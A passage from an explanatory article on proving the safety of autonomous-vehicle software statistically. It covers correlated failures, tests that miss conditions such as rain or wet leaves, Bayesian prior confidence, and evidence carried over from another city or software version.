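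But assuming independence can easily exaggerate the safety of such a system. Suppose the camera has ten chances to see an obstacle in time and misses it on each with 10% probability. If the misses are independent, the camera misses the obstacle all ten times in only one of every ten billion approaches. If the misses happen because low sun blinds the camera for the whole approach, it could miss all ten times in one of every ten approaches. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid this error by assuming the worst case, in which the probability of missing every time equals the lowest miss rate on any single chance.

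The multiplication can also fail if the detection tests don't represent the obstacles that cars meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both obstacles and late detections are more common in rain:

| Condition | Share of distance | Obstacles per 100 km | Detected too late | Collisions per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| Rain | 10% | 5.5 | 0.91% | 5.0 |

The car has about five collisions per 100,000 km, but multiplying the distance-averaged obstacle rate (one per 100 km) by the distance-averaged rate of late detection (0.1%) gives only one. More than half of the obstacles occur in rain, so either the detection tests must include rain in that proportion or the engineers must do the multiplication separately for each condition.

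The example also assumes constant road friction, so a car that detects an obstacle in time always stops. To allow for slippery roads, the engineers can add the share of obstacles that appear where friction is too low:

collisions per km ≤ obstacles per km × (share detected too late + share on roads too slippery to stop)

Adding the failure rates gives an upper bound on the total failure rate without assuming that the failures are independent. If 0.1% of obstacles are detected too late and another 0.5% are on roads that are too slippery, the bound is 0.6%, six times the bound for detection alone. Further camera tests would barely reduce it, because most of it comes from slippery roads.

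### Where the prior confidence comes from

Every Bayesian reduction in the number of trials depends on a number such as θ, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many turned out to have no safety faults after long service. This is a sensible place to start, but the data are scarce. It would take 29 comparable designs, all without a fault, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such designs are fault-free.

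Good development practice alone does not justify a high θ either. Bishop and colleagues point out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both were expensive projects with extensive checks.

One reply is to base θ on a simple safety monitor instead of the whole driving system. Engineers can check a program that brakes for fixed obstacles much more thoroughly than a neural network that plans a route. This is probably the best case for a high θ. But the monitor's success depends on the situations the driving system gets into, so evidence from one car may not apply to another.

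In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) recommend formally interviewing experts, as nuclear risk studies have done, and checking how much the required number of trials changes with θ. For the braking car, reducing θ from 90% to 80% raises the number of clean trials needed from 75 to 156. If experts can't agree on a value within that range, the engineers should plan for 156.

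### Evidence from another place or software version

Prior confidence may also rest on evidence from a place unlike the one where the car will operate. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to move to another. They introduce φ, the assessor's confidence that the death rate in the new city will be no higher than in the old one.

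If φ is 100%, the old miles count in full and the car needs no more miles. At 99%, it needs about 19 million miles in the new city, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than was needed in the first city because the assessor has confidence only that the car will do no worse in the new city, and no direct confidence that it meets the strict goal there. The same calculation applies to a software update, where φ is the confidence that the new version is at least as safe.

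A longer record in the old city can eventually increase the amount of evidence the assessor needs from the new one. If the record is much better than even a very safe car should produce, the least favourable explanation is that the old city was unusually easy.

### A condition missing from both kinds of evidence

The most serious objection is that the prior evidence and the trials can both miss the same conditions. Suppose the simulations, the older model's record and the 75 clean trials all come from dry roads. Before the test, the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the car fails half the time on wet leaves, which would put its failure rate in service above the 1% target. Dry trials come out the same whether or not the car has this fault, so the chance stays at 20%. However many dry trials they run, the engineers can't be more than 80% sure that the car meets the target in service.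 If they hadn't thought of wet leaves, they would report being 95% sure on the same evidence.

A conservative prior doesn't solve this problem, because it is conservative only within the model the engineers chose. Popov compared conservative priors with a Bayesian model that treats operating conditions separately, and found that the conservative prior sometimes gave the more optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee of conservatism would have held if the conservative calculation had included the same conditions. They find a similar problem when a log records failures without their type. In one example with a single failure, recording whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger increased the number of further clean results needed by a factor of about a thousand.

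*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative inference to correlated trials, which cause a related problem. Suppose θ is 90% and ε is 0.1%, but the assessor also thinks there is a 1% chance that the car is bad and the test conditions are so easy that it would never fail in them. In the least favourable case, belief in the 1% claim rises to about 98% after 450 clean trials, then falls to 38% after 5,000. It falls because even a car that fails only once in 1,000 trials would have less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 without a failure, so easy conditions become the more likely explanation.

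The best reply to these objections is to use the trials that good prior evidence saves to test other conditions. If the engineers need only 75 trials on dry asphalt instead of 299, they have time to run 224 elsewhere. Five clean stops on wet leaves would reduce their 20% doubt about that surface to less than 1%.
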